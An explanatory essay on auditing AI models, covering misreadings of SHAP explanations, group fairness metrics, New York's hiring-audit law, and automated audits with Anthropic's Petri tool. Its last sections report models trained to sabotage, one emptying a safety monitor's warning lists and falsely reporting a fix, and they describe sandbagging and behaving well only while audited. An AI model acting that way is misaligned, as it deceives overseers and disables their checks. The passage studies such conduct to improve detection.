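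A partial replication at a bank found much less overconfidence. Baghele (2021), in *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, gave ten data scientists at ING home-loan data with similar faults. Nine noticed the spike from the missing values, but only two noticed the redundant features and only one noticed the duplicate categories. Nobody cited the tool's popularity as a reason to trust it, and average willingness to deploy the model was 2.85 out of 7. The more common failing was to notice something odd and carry on. One participant asked aloud why a curve jumped, called it interesting, and still gave the maximum rating for confidence in the explanation.

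Baghele suspects that the choice of data made a difference. People have ready explanations for why age or education would affect income, but probably not for a feature called "average months in file". Data scientists at a bank may also be more used to having someone challenge their models. Either way, using SHAP doesn't seem to automatically make people overconfident.

### Faster and less accurate

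Neither of these studies had a group without explanation tools, so they can't show whether the tools made anyone worse at auditing. For *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and ran an experiment that included such a group. They divided 119 machine-learning practitioners among five conditions, all using the census data with the false ages and the repeated education feature.

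The control group had an ordinary notebook with a model but no ready-made explanation plots. Two groups had static plots, from either an additive model or SHAP. The other two groups had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let a user change a person's details and see how the prediction changes. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income.

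| Condition | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
| Additive model, static plots | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| SHAP, static plots | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

People with static plots took about a fifth as long as the control group to answer the questions and were less accurate. Kaur and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as 17%, which is the gap in percentage points between the control group and the SHAP group. As a proportion of the control group's score, the loss is more than a quarter.

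People using interactive tools answered about as quickly as those with static plots, did no better, and found the work harder. One complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". The researchers had expected the interactive tools to slow people down and make them think.

The scores look even worse compared with random guessing. Each question had five options and the researchers accepted two of them as correct, so guessing would average 40%. All four groups with tools scored within about four points of that. Perhaps the tools left people with almost no understanding of the model, or perhaps many participants didn't try very hard, since they received a $25 gift card whatever their score.

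The control group also had access to explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking the features by importance, and a hint supplied the plot that the other groups saw for a single prediction. Participants could also find or write more code. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with explanations that people had to work for. It is good evidence that making explanations convenient can hurt auditors' performance, but weak evidence that auditors would do better without explanations. The control group also used a different model, and its members must have spent some of their 20 minutes coding rather than thinking about the answers.

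### Why people might stop checking

Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's account of how people decide with limited time, information and attention. People rarely compare every option and usually satisfice, meaning they settle for an answer that is good enough by their own standard. Choosing a highly rated dish without reading the rest of the menu is a sensible way to order dinner, but an auditor whose standard is "the chart looks reasonable" will pass any faulty model that produces a reasonable-looking chart.

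The groups with static plots behaved roughly as this theory predicts. They spent less time and effort, used fewer hints and gave worse answers. Across all five conditions, people who gave more correct answers tended to be less confident in them, although the correlation was modest (−0.25).

But the experiment can't show that people answered badly because they stopped early. The tools changed both the time people took and the accuracy of their answers, and a third factor, such as confusing plots, could explain both. To test that, researchers would have to vary the time separately, for example by imposing a deadline. No one measured what participants considered good enough, either.

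The interactive tools don't fit the theory easily. Kaur and colleagues had predicted that people would spend more time and less effort with them. Instead, people spent less time and more effort, compared with static plots or the control group's time. They named this pattern "surviving" and suggested that frustrated users also settle for quick answers. That may be right, but the theory is hard to disprove if it can explain quick answers with both easy tools and exhausting ones.

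They also cite as evidence that people with tools often chose answers that were merely plausible. But three of the five options were of this kind, so random clicking would land on one 60% of the time. The four groups with tools chose them in 280 of 470 answers, which is also about 60%. The specific mistakes are more informative. When people with static plots chose a plausible but wrong answer, they mostly chose the one that looked most obvious in the chart.

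Earlier experiments suggest that information overload may also be to blame. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, and some also saw the formula's weights.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula overpriced. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States. The weights were the whole model, so people who saw them could not have been misled by an approximation.

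The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a short warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

These experiments also contain a good argument for transparency. The researchers found the formula's weakness by reading its weights, and they point out that this would have been harder with a model they couldn't read. They were looking for an input that would break the formula, which is closer to a model auditor's task than the apartment pricing the participants were doing.

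### Wrong conclusions from correct scores

Even an auditor who reads a chart slowly can draw a conclusion that it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. When they wanted to know something it didn't show, they rarely said that they couldn't tell. Instead, they assumed something about how the explanation worked and based their answer on that.

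Four of the nine treated feature attribution as a guide to cause and effect. If a feature had a negative score, they thought increasing its value would improve the result. Suppose a model gives applicants a 0.60 chance of approval if they have three loans, 0.30 if they have six and 0.10 if they have nine, and the average chance is 0.40. If nothing else matters, an applicant with six loans gets a score of −0.10 for the number of loans, but taking out three more would reduce the chance of approval from 0.30 to 0.10.

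People can also mistake a pattern in the model for a cause in the world. One data scientist in the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues thought it reasonable that the model rated widowed people as more likely to be high earners, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. The plot contained nothing about inheritance. The participant supplied a reason for a pattern that deserved investigation, then took the pattern as a sign that the model was sound.

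Auditors can be just as tempted to generalise from one case. All nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed assumed that a curve showing how one applicant's prediction would change also held for other applicants. But a feature's effect can differ from person to person. In the two-feature model used earlier to illustrate SHAP, adding A raises the output by 0.40 for someone who has B, but by only 0.20 for someone who doesn't. Likewise, even if sex has a score near zero in one woman's loan refusal, the model may still use it heavily for other women.

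The most dangerous conclusion an auditor can draw is probably that a feature with a low score plays no part in the model. Suppose that being recorded as a man raises the model's output for an applicant by 0.30 above the average, and that the dataset records this information twice, as "sex" and as "title" (Mr or Ms). If the model relies equally on both, SHAP gives each of them 0.15. The total effect on the applicant is still 0.30, but an auditor who reads the scores one at a time sees two effects half that size. With ten copies, each would get 0.03 and might not appear on a chart of the top features.

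Removing one copy and retraining the model doesn't solve the problem. *Feature Importance* (2023) explains that the model loses no accuracy without a feature that is perfectly correlated with another, so this test gives the feature an importance of zero. The auditor would have to remove "sex" and "title" together, and would first need to realise that they carry the same information.

The split can also depend on the version of SHAP. If the model uses "sex" but not "title", a version that treats the features as independent gives them 0.30 and 0. A version that accounts for their correlation gives them 0.15 each, because knowing someone's title is enough to predict the model's output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends both versions as answers to different questions. The first can test the model on impossible combinations of features, while the second can give credit to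 a feature the model doesn't use. An auditor who doesn't know which version produced the chart can't tell whether a score of 0.15 means that the model uses the feature. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a positive score also doesn't show that a feature adds anything the others don't.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a score of exactly zero doesn't prove a feature is irrelevant. This can happen when a feature's effects cancel out. Suppose a model outputs 0.50 for an applicant with neither feature A nor feature B, 0.70 with A alone, 0.60 with B alone and 0.40 with both. Adding A first raises the output by 0.20, and adding it after B lowers the output by 0.20. SHAP averages the two and gives A a score of zero, although removing A from an applicant who has both would raise the output from 0.40 to 0.60.

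Practitioners do draw this conclusion from low scores. One of Baghele's participants worried about leakage, where training data contains information that wouldn't be available when making a real prediction. They decided leakage was unlikely because a feature had a low SHAP value. That feature was one of the redundant pair, however, so its score may have understated the influence of the information it carried. In the 2020 survey, the data scientist who mentioned inheritance also judged from the top features that ethnicity and gender bias had little effect on the model. But marital status was among the model's strongest predictors and could have acted as a proxy for sex.

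### Whether better tools and training would help

Supporters of explanation tools can reply that people misread them because the designs are poor and the instructions inadequate. The 2020 survey offers some support for this. Data scientists read the additive model's graphs more accurately than SHAP plots and with less effort, and they were more sceptical of the model when the additive model's plots were nonsensical. But everyone in the survey had access to a tutorial, and hardly anyone could explain the score axis afterwards. In the apartment experiments, one specific, well-timed warning helped people more than seeing the full formula.

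Newer tools have had mixed results. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds generated text to SHAP plots, and laypeople rated the result easier to understand. These ratings don't show that people would find more faults, and in the 2024 experiment people who found their tools more usable also put in less effort. *FINCH* (2025) shows visually how features interact. The participants in its user study all had plenty of machine-learning experience and knew SHAP well, but they all struggled with the display of interactions, though three eventually felt they understood it.

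Confusing plots don't always produce misplaced trust. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the European Union's data protection law, some expert participants called SHAP plots uninformative or too difficult, and two thought they might be misleading. Those experts might misread a plot, but they probably wouldn't approve a model just because it came with one.

The best evidence for the reply comes from Xuan and colleagues, who first found that more information was not enough. Their nine interviewees saw three types of explanation on one dashboard, but tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered questions with a more suitable explanation didn't reliably correct them either, because it never told them how they had misread the first one.

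The researchers then built a chatbot that says why the current explanation can't answer a question before it offers one that can. They tested it with 316 people online, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person practised with one type of explanation and then answered ten questions without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was that the explanation didn't contain the information needed.

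| Help during practice | Feature scores: unanswerable questions recognised | Single-feature curves: unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and a brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also offers a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With feature scores, people's accuracy on the questions that the explanation could answer also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4%, so they hadn't simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often. Extra practice may account for part of the gain, since the chatbot groups spent five or six minutes longer on the study, but it can't easily account for the difference between the two chatbots, whose users took about the same time.

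This is a large improvement from a short lesson, but the lesson closely matched the test. The researchers had programmed the chatbot with misreadings from their interviews, and participants answered questions about the same kinds of misreading a few minutes later. Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Xuan and colleagues haven't tested the chatbot on experts, and the participants were not looking for a fault in the model, so it is unknown whether the training would help an auditor catch one.

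## The case for measuring outcomes across groups

An auditor can also ignore how a model reaches its decisions and compare those decisions across groups. Supporters of this approach hold that discrimination lies in what happens to people. If, among applicants who would have repaid, a lender's model rejects far more women than men, those women lose out whether the model used their sex, their occupation or some mix of inputs that no chart would reveal. Comparing outcomes also means the auditor does not have to interpret SHAP scores, which data scientists often misread.

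In a well-known 2016 analysis, the news organisation ProPublica compared reoffending predictions from the program COMPAS with what defendants went on to do. *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?* (Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, 2023) recounts that COMPAS more often predicted a new crime for Black defendants who didn't commit one, and more often predicted no new crime for white defendants who did commit one. This result holds regardless of how the program calculated its scores.

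### Four ways to compare two groups

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a loan, and the model approves 200 from A and 150 from B. The auditor also knows which applicants were qualified, meaning they would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Approved | 200 (40%) | 150 (30%) |
| Qualified applicants | 250 | 150 |
| Qualified and approved | 175 (70% of the qualified) | 105 (70%) |
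| Unqualified applicants | 250 | 350 |
| Unqualified but approved | 25 (10% of the unqualified) | 45 (13%) |

Whether the model is fair depends on which rows the auditor compares:

- Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. The model fails, with a gap of 10 percentage points.
- The impact ratio is a group's approval rate divided by the rate of the most approved group. For B it is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.
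- Equal opportunity requires the model to approve the same share of qualified people in every group. The model passes, at 70% for both.
- Equalized odds adds that the model must also approve the same share of unqualified people. Strictly it fails, at 10% against 13%.

The 0.8 threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule that US agencies apply to hiring. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that it is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. Whether a model passes also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The model refuses 60% of A and 70% of B, so the same decisions would pass if the auditor compared refusals (60/70, or 0.86) instead of approvals.

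### How much of a gap could be chance

Two groups of applicants will rarely have identical approval rates even if the model treats them alike. To see how far chance could account for a gap, the auditor calculates its standard error:

√[ 0.40 × 0.60 / 500 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 500 ] = 0.03

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the interval for the 10-point gap is about 4 to 16 points. The auditor can be fairly confident that B's true approval rate is lower, but not that the difference is large.

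With 50 applicants per group and the same rates, the interval runs from about −9 to 29 points. This result is compatible with no gap and with a gap three times as large as in the original example, so reporting that the auditor "found no bias" would be a mistake. The four-fifths rule does not account for this uncertainty. If a model approves 40% of both groups in the long run, two samples of 50 will produce an impact ratio below 0.8 about a third of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for samples of 500.

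Testing equal opportunity takes a larger sample than testing demographic parity, because it uses only qualified people. The loan model approved 70% of qualified applicants in both groups, but those rates come from only 250 people in A and 150 in B. The confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about −9 to 9 points. The model met the criterion on this sample, but it could still be approving qualified people from B noticeably less often in general. The 3-point difference that made it fail equalized odds could also easily be due to chance.

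### Why the metrics conflict

The loan model satisfies equal opportunity and fails demographic parity because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people: 50% in A and 30% in B. A group's approval rate is

(base rate × share of the qualified approved) + ((1 − base rate) × share of the unqualified approved)

Suppose the lender wants equalized odds and cuts approvals of unqualified people in B to 10%, the rate in A. B now gets 140 approvals instead of 150. The model is fairer as measured by equalized odds, but the impact ratio has dropped from 0.75 to 0.70.

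Tuning the model can't avoid this. If a model approves a share t of qualified people and a share f of unqualified people in both groups, the gap in approval rates is (t − f) × (difference in base rates). Here that is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, in which case the model doesn't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones. Even a perfect model, which approved every qualified person and nobody else, would approve 50% of A and 30% of B. Its impact ratio would be 0.60, lower than the flawed model's.

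Demographic parity and equal opportunity can hold together. The lender could approve another 50 unqualified people from B, which would bring both groups to 200 approvals and keep the approval rate for qualified people at 70%. But it would then be lending to 27% of the unqualified people in B and 10% of those in A, and a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off.

Past prejudice can distort the base rates. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so "qualified" often means something like "approved by a loan officer in the past". If those officers were prejudiced against B, a model can satisfy equal opportunity by copying them. Demographic parity doesn't need that label, which is a good reason to report it even where nobody expects the rates to be equal. Johnson and colleagues add that fairness and accuracy need not conflict, since a bank that turns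 away Black applicants because of their race also loses customers who would have repaid.

### What people do with fairness reports

Software can calculate these comparisons for dozens of groups in seconds. Someone then has to decide which results matter, and the layout of the report seems to affect that decision. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) asked 16 people who train models at a large technology company to audit two fictitious systems for rating employees. The tool calculated ten measures for each combination of ethnicity and gender, such as accuracy and the share of people rated above expectations. It reported the 12 measures on which a group differed significantly from everyone else.

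Each participant used two versions. One showed every measure and highlighted the 12 in yellow. The other listed only the 12, and participants were told beforehand that they could click on a group's name to see the rest. They then bookmarked whatever they thought deserved further investigation.

| Average per participant | Highlighted in full report | List |
|---|---|---|
| Reported measures bookmarked (of 12) | 7.3 | 8.2 |
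| Unreported measures bookmarked | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Minutes spent | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Only the difference in unreported measures was statistically significant. People had sensible reasons for their choices. One participant bookmarked a low accuracy because the group was also rare in the training data, and another looked for employees wrongly given the lowest rating, because that error would harm them. A significance test doesn't measure harm, and in a small group it can easily miss a large gap. Testing ten measures for each of a dozen groups would also take 120 tests, and a 5% threshold would produce about six false alarms even if the model treated everyone alike.

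Law and colleagues counted what people chose to look into but had no correct answers to compare their choices with, so the study can't show that either version made anyone a better auditor. It does suggest that a short list of problems discourages people from looking beyond it, much as ready-made explanation plots seemed to discourage data scientists from running their own checks.

Johnson and colleagues studied how people choose a model rather than how they audit one. They gave 54 software-engineering students three datasets and three toolkits: scikit-learn, a standard library without fairness metrics; IBM's AI Fairness 360, which has more than 70 definitions of fairness and quality; and their own fairkit-learn. Fairkit-learn trains many models and plots the results, leaving out any model that another beats on one chosen metric and at least matches on the others. In one example with the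 COMPAS data, this reduced about 80 models to seven.

The students had to find the most accurate model, the fairest one, and the best balance of the two. AI Fairness 360 generally led them to the fairest models. When they wanted a balance, fairkit-learn gave them fairer models with almost no loss of accuracy. But the researchers scored the models on the kind of metrics that the fairness toolkits calculate and scikit-learn doesn't, which makes the result less impressive. The students also did the work as homework, and some failed to pick the fairest model even when looking at the plot.

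When students used scikit-learn without fairness metrics, 25 of them judged fairness by some number, and 21 of those used accuracy or something close to it. Eight of them chose a model because it had the highest accuracy, while three thought lower accuracy was a sign of fairness. Another 15 students described their choice as an educated guess. A toolkit that printed approval rates by group would at least have given the students a relevant measure to debate.

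### Counting errors or inspecting explanations

In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) tested both approaches on the same models. They trained image classifiers to tell doctors from nurses and controlled the bias by changing how many of the doctors and nurses in the training photographs were men. They then audited the classifiers directly by comparing their accuracy for men and women on photographs with known labels.

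They generated the explanations with Grad-CAM, which highlights the region of an image that contributed most to the model's decision. They examined 200 explanations for each classifier and counted how many highlighted the face, hair or another sign of gender, rather than something like a stethoscope.

| Training photographs | Accuracy gap between men and women (points) | Explanations highlighting gender |
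|---|---|---|
| All doctors male, all nurses female | 19.4 | 19% |
| Three-quarters of doctors male, three-quarters of nurses female | 3.7 | 20% |
| Balanced | 2.0 | 16% |
| One-quarter of doctors male, one-quarter of nurses female | 9.2 | 18% |
| All doctors female, all nurses male | 25.9 | 19% |

The accuracy gap varied widely across the classifiers, but the explanations hardly changed. An auditor who saw 16% for the balanced classifier might well have called it biased, and could not have known that the figure for an extremely biased one was only 19%. A more complex measure, which combined the explanations with the classifier's errors in each group, put the five classifiers in nearly the right order. But it gave 59.6 for the first classifier, whose real gap was 19.4 points, and it required more explanations than the simple count.

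Tong and Kagal also tried TCAV, which uses example images that the user supplies to measure how strongly a concept such as "men" contributes to a prediction. It didn't estimate the degree of bias well either. The researchers also found that their example images of men and women showed mostly white people, so they were partly measuring race.

The two researchers judged the Grad-CAM images themselves, so the study shows what the explanations contained, but not how auditors in general would interpret them. The direct audit also had the advantage of gender labels for every photograph. Still, Wang and colleagues' word-swapping results for text suggest the same conclusion.

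Measuring overall accuracy would not have replaced comparing groups. The classifier trained only on male doctors and female nurses scored 79.3% on test photographs with the same imbalance, slightly better than the 77.8% scored by the classifier trained on balanced data.

### Auditing with a few hundred queries

Outside auditors often have to pay for each query to a model or work within a query limit, and precisely estimating a gap between groups can take thousands of queries. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) describe BAFA, a method that chooses queries instead of drawing them at random. It estimates the gap between groups in AUROC, which for a hate-speech filter measures how often the filter scores a hateful comment about a group above a harmless one.

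1. The auditor assembles a large pool of comments with known labels and groups, and sends a small balanced sample to the filter.
2. BAFA trains two small language models, both of which must roughly reproduce the scores received so far. Within that limit, it pushes one towards the largest possible gap between groups and the other towards the smallest. The true gap should lie somewhere between the two.
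3. It looks for the comments on which the two small models disagree most, and sends those to the filter. A comment on which they already agree would do little to narrow the range.
4. It retrains both models with the new scores and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough. The estimate is the midpoint.

Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws comments at random from each group. They repeated each audit 20 times and recorded how many queries it took for the average error to drop below a target.

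| Audited model | Target error | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech filter | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Hate-speech filter | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |

BAFA did best on the filter, in which the researchers had planted a severe gap of about 0.14. The filter was also built on the same type of language model that BAFA uses for its estimates. On GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger commercial model, BAFA was less accurate than random sampling for the first hundred or so queries and then overtook it. The real gap there was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself.

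The range between the two small models contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the filter, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise treating the range as a working guide rather than a guarantee when the audited model differs from the small ones. BAFA also needs a good deal of computing time, and it reduces only the number of queries, so someone still has to label the pool.

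They argue that a range is more useful than a pass or fail, and that an auditor should declare a violation only if the whole range lies beyond the legal limit. With 500 applicants per group in the loan example, the range for the gap in approval rates was 4 to 16 points. A regulator that tolerated a gap of 3 points could declare a violation, while one that tolerated 5 would need more data.

### New York's hiring audits

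Since July 2023, New York City has required counts of outcomes by group for software that makes or substantially assists with hiring or promotion decisions. Under the city's Local Law 144, an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the software gives candidates a score, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias. If two groups have 100 candidates each and 50 from each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect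 1. But if all of the top 20 scores went to group A, an employer that interviews only those 20 candidates will see nobody from group B.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although other anti-discrimination laws would continue to apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

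Few employers seem to have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and had found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

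In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Each audit compares many groups with whichever did best, and small groups will produce low ratios by chance, so this doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants did worse than white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

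The published ratios can also hide gaps. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several these applicants outnumbered the ones with known details. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, a group's true selection rate must lie between

selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

The lower figure is the rate if all x applicants belonged to the group and the software rejected them, and the upper figure is the rate if it selected them all. If the loan example included 100 more such applicants, B's approval rate could be anywhere from 25% to 42%. With A's rate held at 40%, the impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.04. Collecting more applicants with the same share of missing records wouldn't narrow these ranges.

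Calculated this way, 70% of the impact ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the people with missing demographic data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they were distributed like the applicants whose demographics are known, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the one that posted the audit. Auditors may use test data where real data is too scarce, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit of random scores will tend to find equal treatment however biased the software is. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which that auditor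 had failed a tool.

The city caught few of these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

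### What a count leaves out

Because the metrics conflict, a developer can usually find one that makes its model look fair. The lender in the example would advertise equal opportunity, and its critics would quote the impact ratio of 0.75. Legislators can choose the metric in advance, as New York did, but then every auditor must use it, even for tools it doesn't suit. Publishing several metrics with their intervals seems better. Someone must still decide which inequality is unfair, and the people a system affects may disagree with its developer. Supporters can fairly reply that this disagreement exists anyway, and that publishing the numbers makes it visible.

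An auditor can also miss a group by not thinking of it. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 white women, 60 of 100 Black men, 20 of 100 white men and 20 of 100 Black women. Women and men both have an approval rate of 40%, and so do Black and white applicants, but Black women are approved a third as often as white women. New York's audits would reveal this because they combine race and sex. They don't have to cover age or disability, however, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Because of this exclusion, audits often had no impact ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Adding more groups only partly solves the problem, since each one contains fewer people and every extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

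Group metrics don't reveal faults that affect all groups equally. A fairness report would not have shown that the wolf classifier relied on snow in the background, because this fault put no group of people at a disadvantage.

The most common complaint is that measuring a gap doesn't reveal its cause. B's lower approval rate might come from a proxy feature, poor data about B, or a real difference in ability to repay, and an auditor who can't tell which will struggle to recommend a repair. The usual reply is that the count shows where to investigate, and that the auditor can count again after each attempted repair to see if it worked. Sometimes the developer can narrow a gap without knowing its cause, by constraining approval rates as in Kaufman and colleagues' repaired loan model. But if the gap came from poor data about B, the constraint would equalise approval rates while the model kept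 approving the wrong people within B.

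## The case for automated audits reviewed by people

Supporters of automated audits want AI agents to gather the evidence and people to judge it. These agents are language models that use software and work through many steps. A loan model produces one kind of decision, so an auditor can collect and count its decisions, but a language model accepts any text, and many companies also let it write code, search files and work for hours on its own. Some faults appear only after a dozen messages, or only in one kind of task. When Anthropic released Petri, a tool for automated audits, in October 2025, it argued that a model has far more possible behaviours than researchers can test by hand.

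### How the loop works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would resort to blackmail to protect its goals. Without automation, the researcher has to invent a company, write its emails, build the software the model will use, run the test and read the results. Petri takes over most of this work:

1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes in plain language what to test.
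2. An auditor agent plays every other part in the scene. It sends messages as the user, invents tools and makes up their results. It can also return to an earlier point and try something else, or write the opening words of the model's reply.
3. A second language model, the judge, scores each finished transcript for qualities such as deception or flattery, and summarizes it.
4. A person reads the highest-scoring transcripts, decides what they show and revises the instructions.

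In a pilot with 111 instructions and 14 models, several models reported their fictional employers for wrongdoing. When the researchers changed one part of the scene at a time, they found that reports became rarer if the model had less freedom to act or the company's leaders weren't involved. But some models also reported harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggested that these models might be following a familiar kind of story rather than trying to prevent harm. People had to come up with this interpretation themselves from the transcripts the agent supplied.

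Models can often detect a test from odd details, and may then behave differently than they would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and some measures against this problem. For version 3, Anthropic introduced an add-on that tests models with the instructions and surrounding software they would have in real use.

### Five models, one auditor and two hours

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used an auditing game to test the full auditing process at Anthropic. The planted fault was a tendency to sabotage Anthropic's own work, and the auditor didn't know which models had it.

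The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. They instructed it to sabotage the company and collected its responses to real internal requests. Then they deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained copies of the model on what remained so that the copies would sabotage without being told to. Two of the three saboteurs learned from responses meant to be subtle, and one of these also trained on invented documents that gave it a motive. The third learned from responses meant to do as much damage as possible. None was trained to hide from an audit. The two benign models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

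The agent worked through about 700 seed instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A single human auditor, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models. That allowed about three seconds per transcript, so the auditor started with those with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

Some of the evidence was blatant. When one saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs, which left the monitor unable to detect anything, and reported that the problem was fixed.

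The auditor classified all five models correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each benign model. The agent's overall report and average scores revealed only the saboteur that had learned to do the most damage.

### Why the averages and summaries buried the evidence

The judge had almost always detected sabotage in the individual transcripts, but the software lost that evidence when it combined the scores. Suppose 400 transcripts of one model have an average score of 2 out of 10. If four of them contain sabotage and score 9 instead of 2, the average rises by 4 × 7 / 400, or 0.07. If individual scores typically vary by about 2 points, chance can easily move the average by 0.1. A person who sorts the transcripts by score will still find those four near the top.

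The benign models made this worse because they also misbehaved, in scattered and erratic ways, so their averages were about as high as those of the two subtler saboteurs. The overall summaries left out the clear examples of sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the averages would have been enough if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. But judging these five models against Sonnet 4.5 would probably have raised false alarms about both benign ones.

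The auditor avoided those false alarms by following up on suspicious evidence. For example, one benign model wrote a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The auditor looked for more examples, could not substantiate any, and kept the probability below 50%.

A second agent that reread the top transcripts might have done as well as a person, since the individual scores and summaries were mostly right, but Treutlein and colleagues didn't test this. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for reading transcripts one at a time than for having a human read them.

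Five models are also too few to estimate an error rate. Someone who guessed would classify all five correctly one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew that exactly three were saboteurs. An auditor who wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear the two in this study a quarter of the time. The only auditor was one of the study's authors and had experience with this kind of audit, so other people might do worse.

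These saboteurs were easier to catch than a competent saboteur would be. They sometimes misbehaved in coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, and some stated their intentions outright. A model could instead do slightly worse work and make the flaws look like honest mistakes. No single transcript would then prove sabotage, and an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents do this effectively. A model that recognized the audit could also behave well until it was over.

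Finally, Anthropic tested its own audit on its own models, with one of its employees. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see the results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses the tool. That makes the software more independent, but an outside group would still need to repeat the game.

### Agents as test subjects

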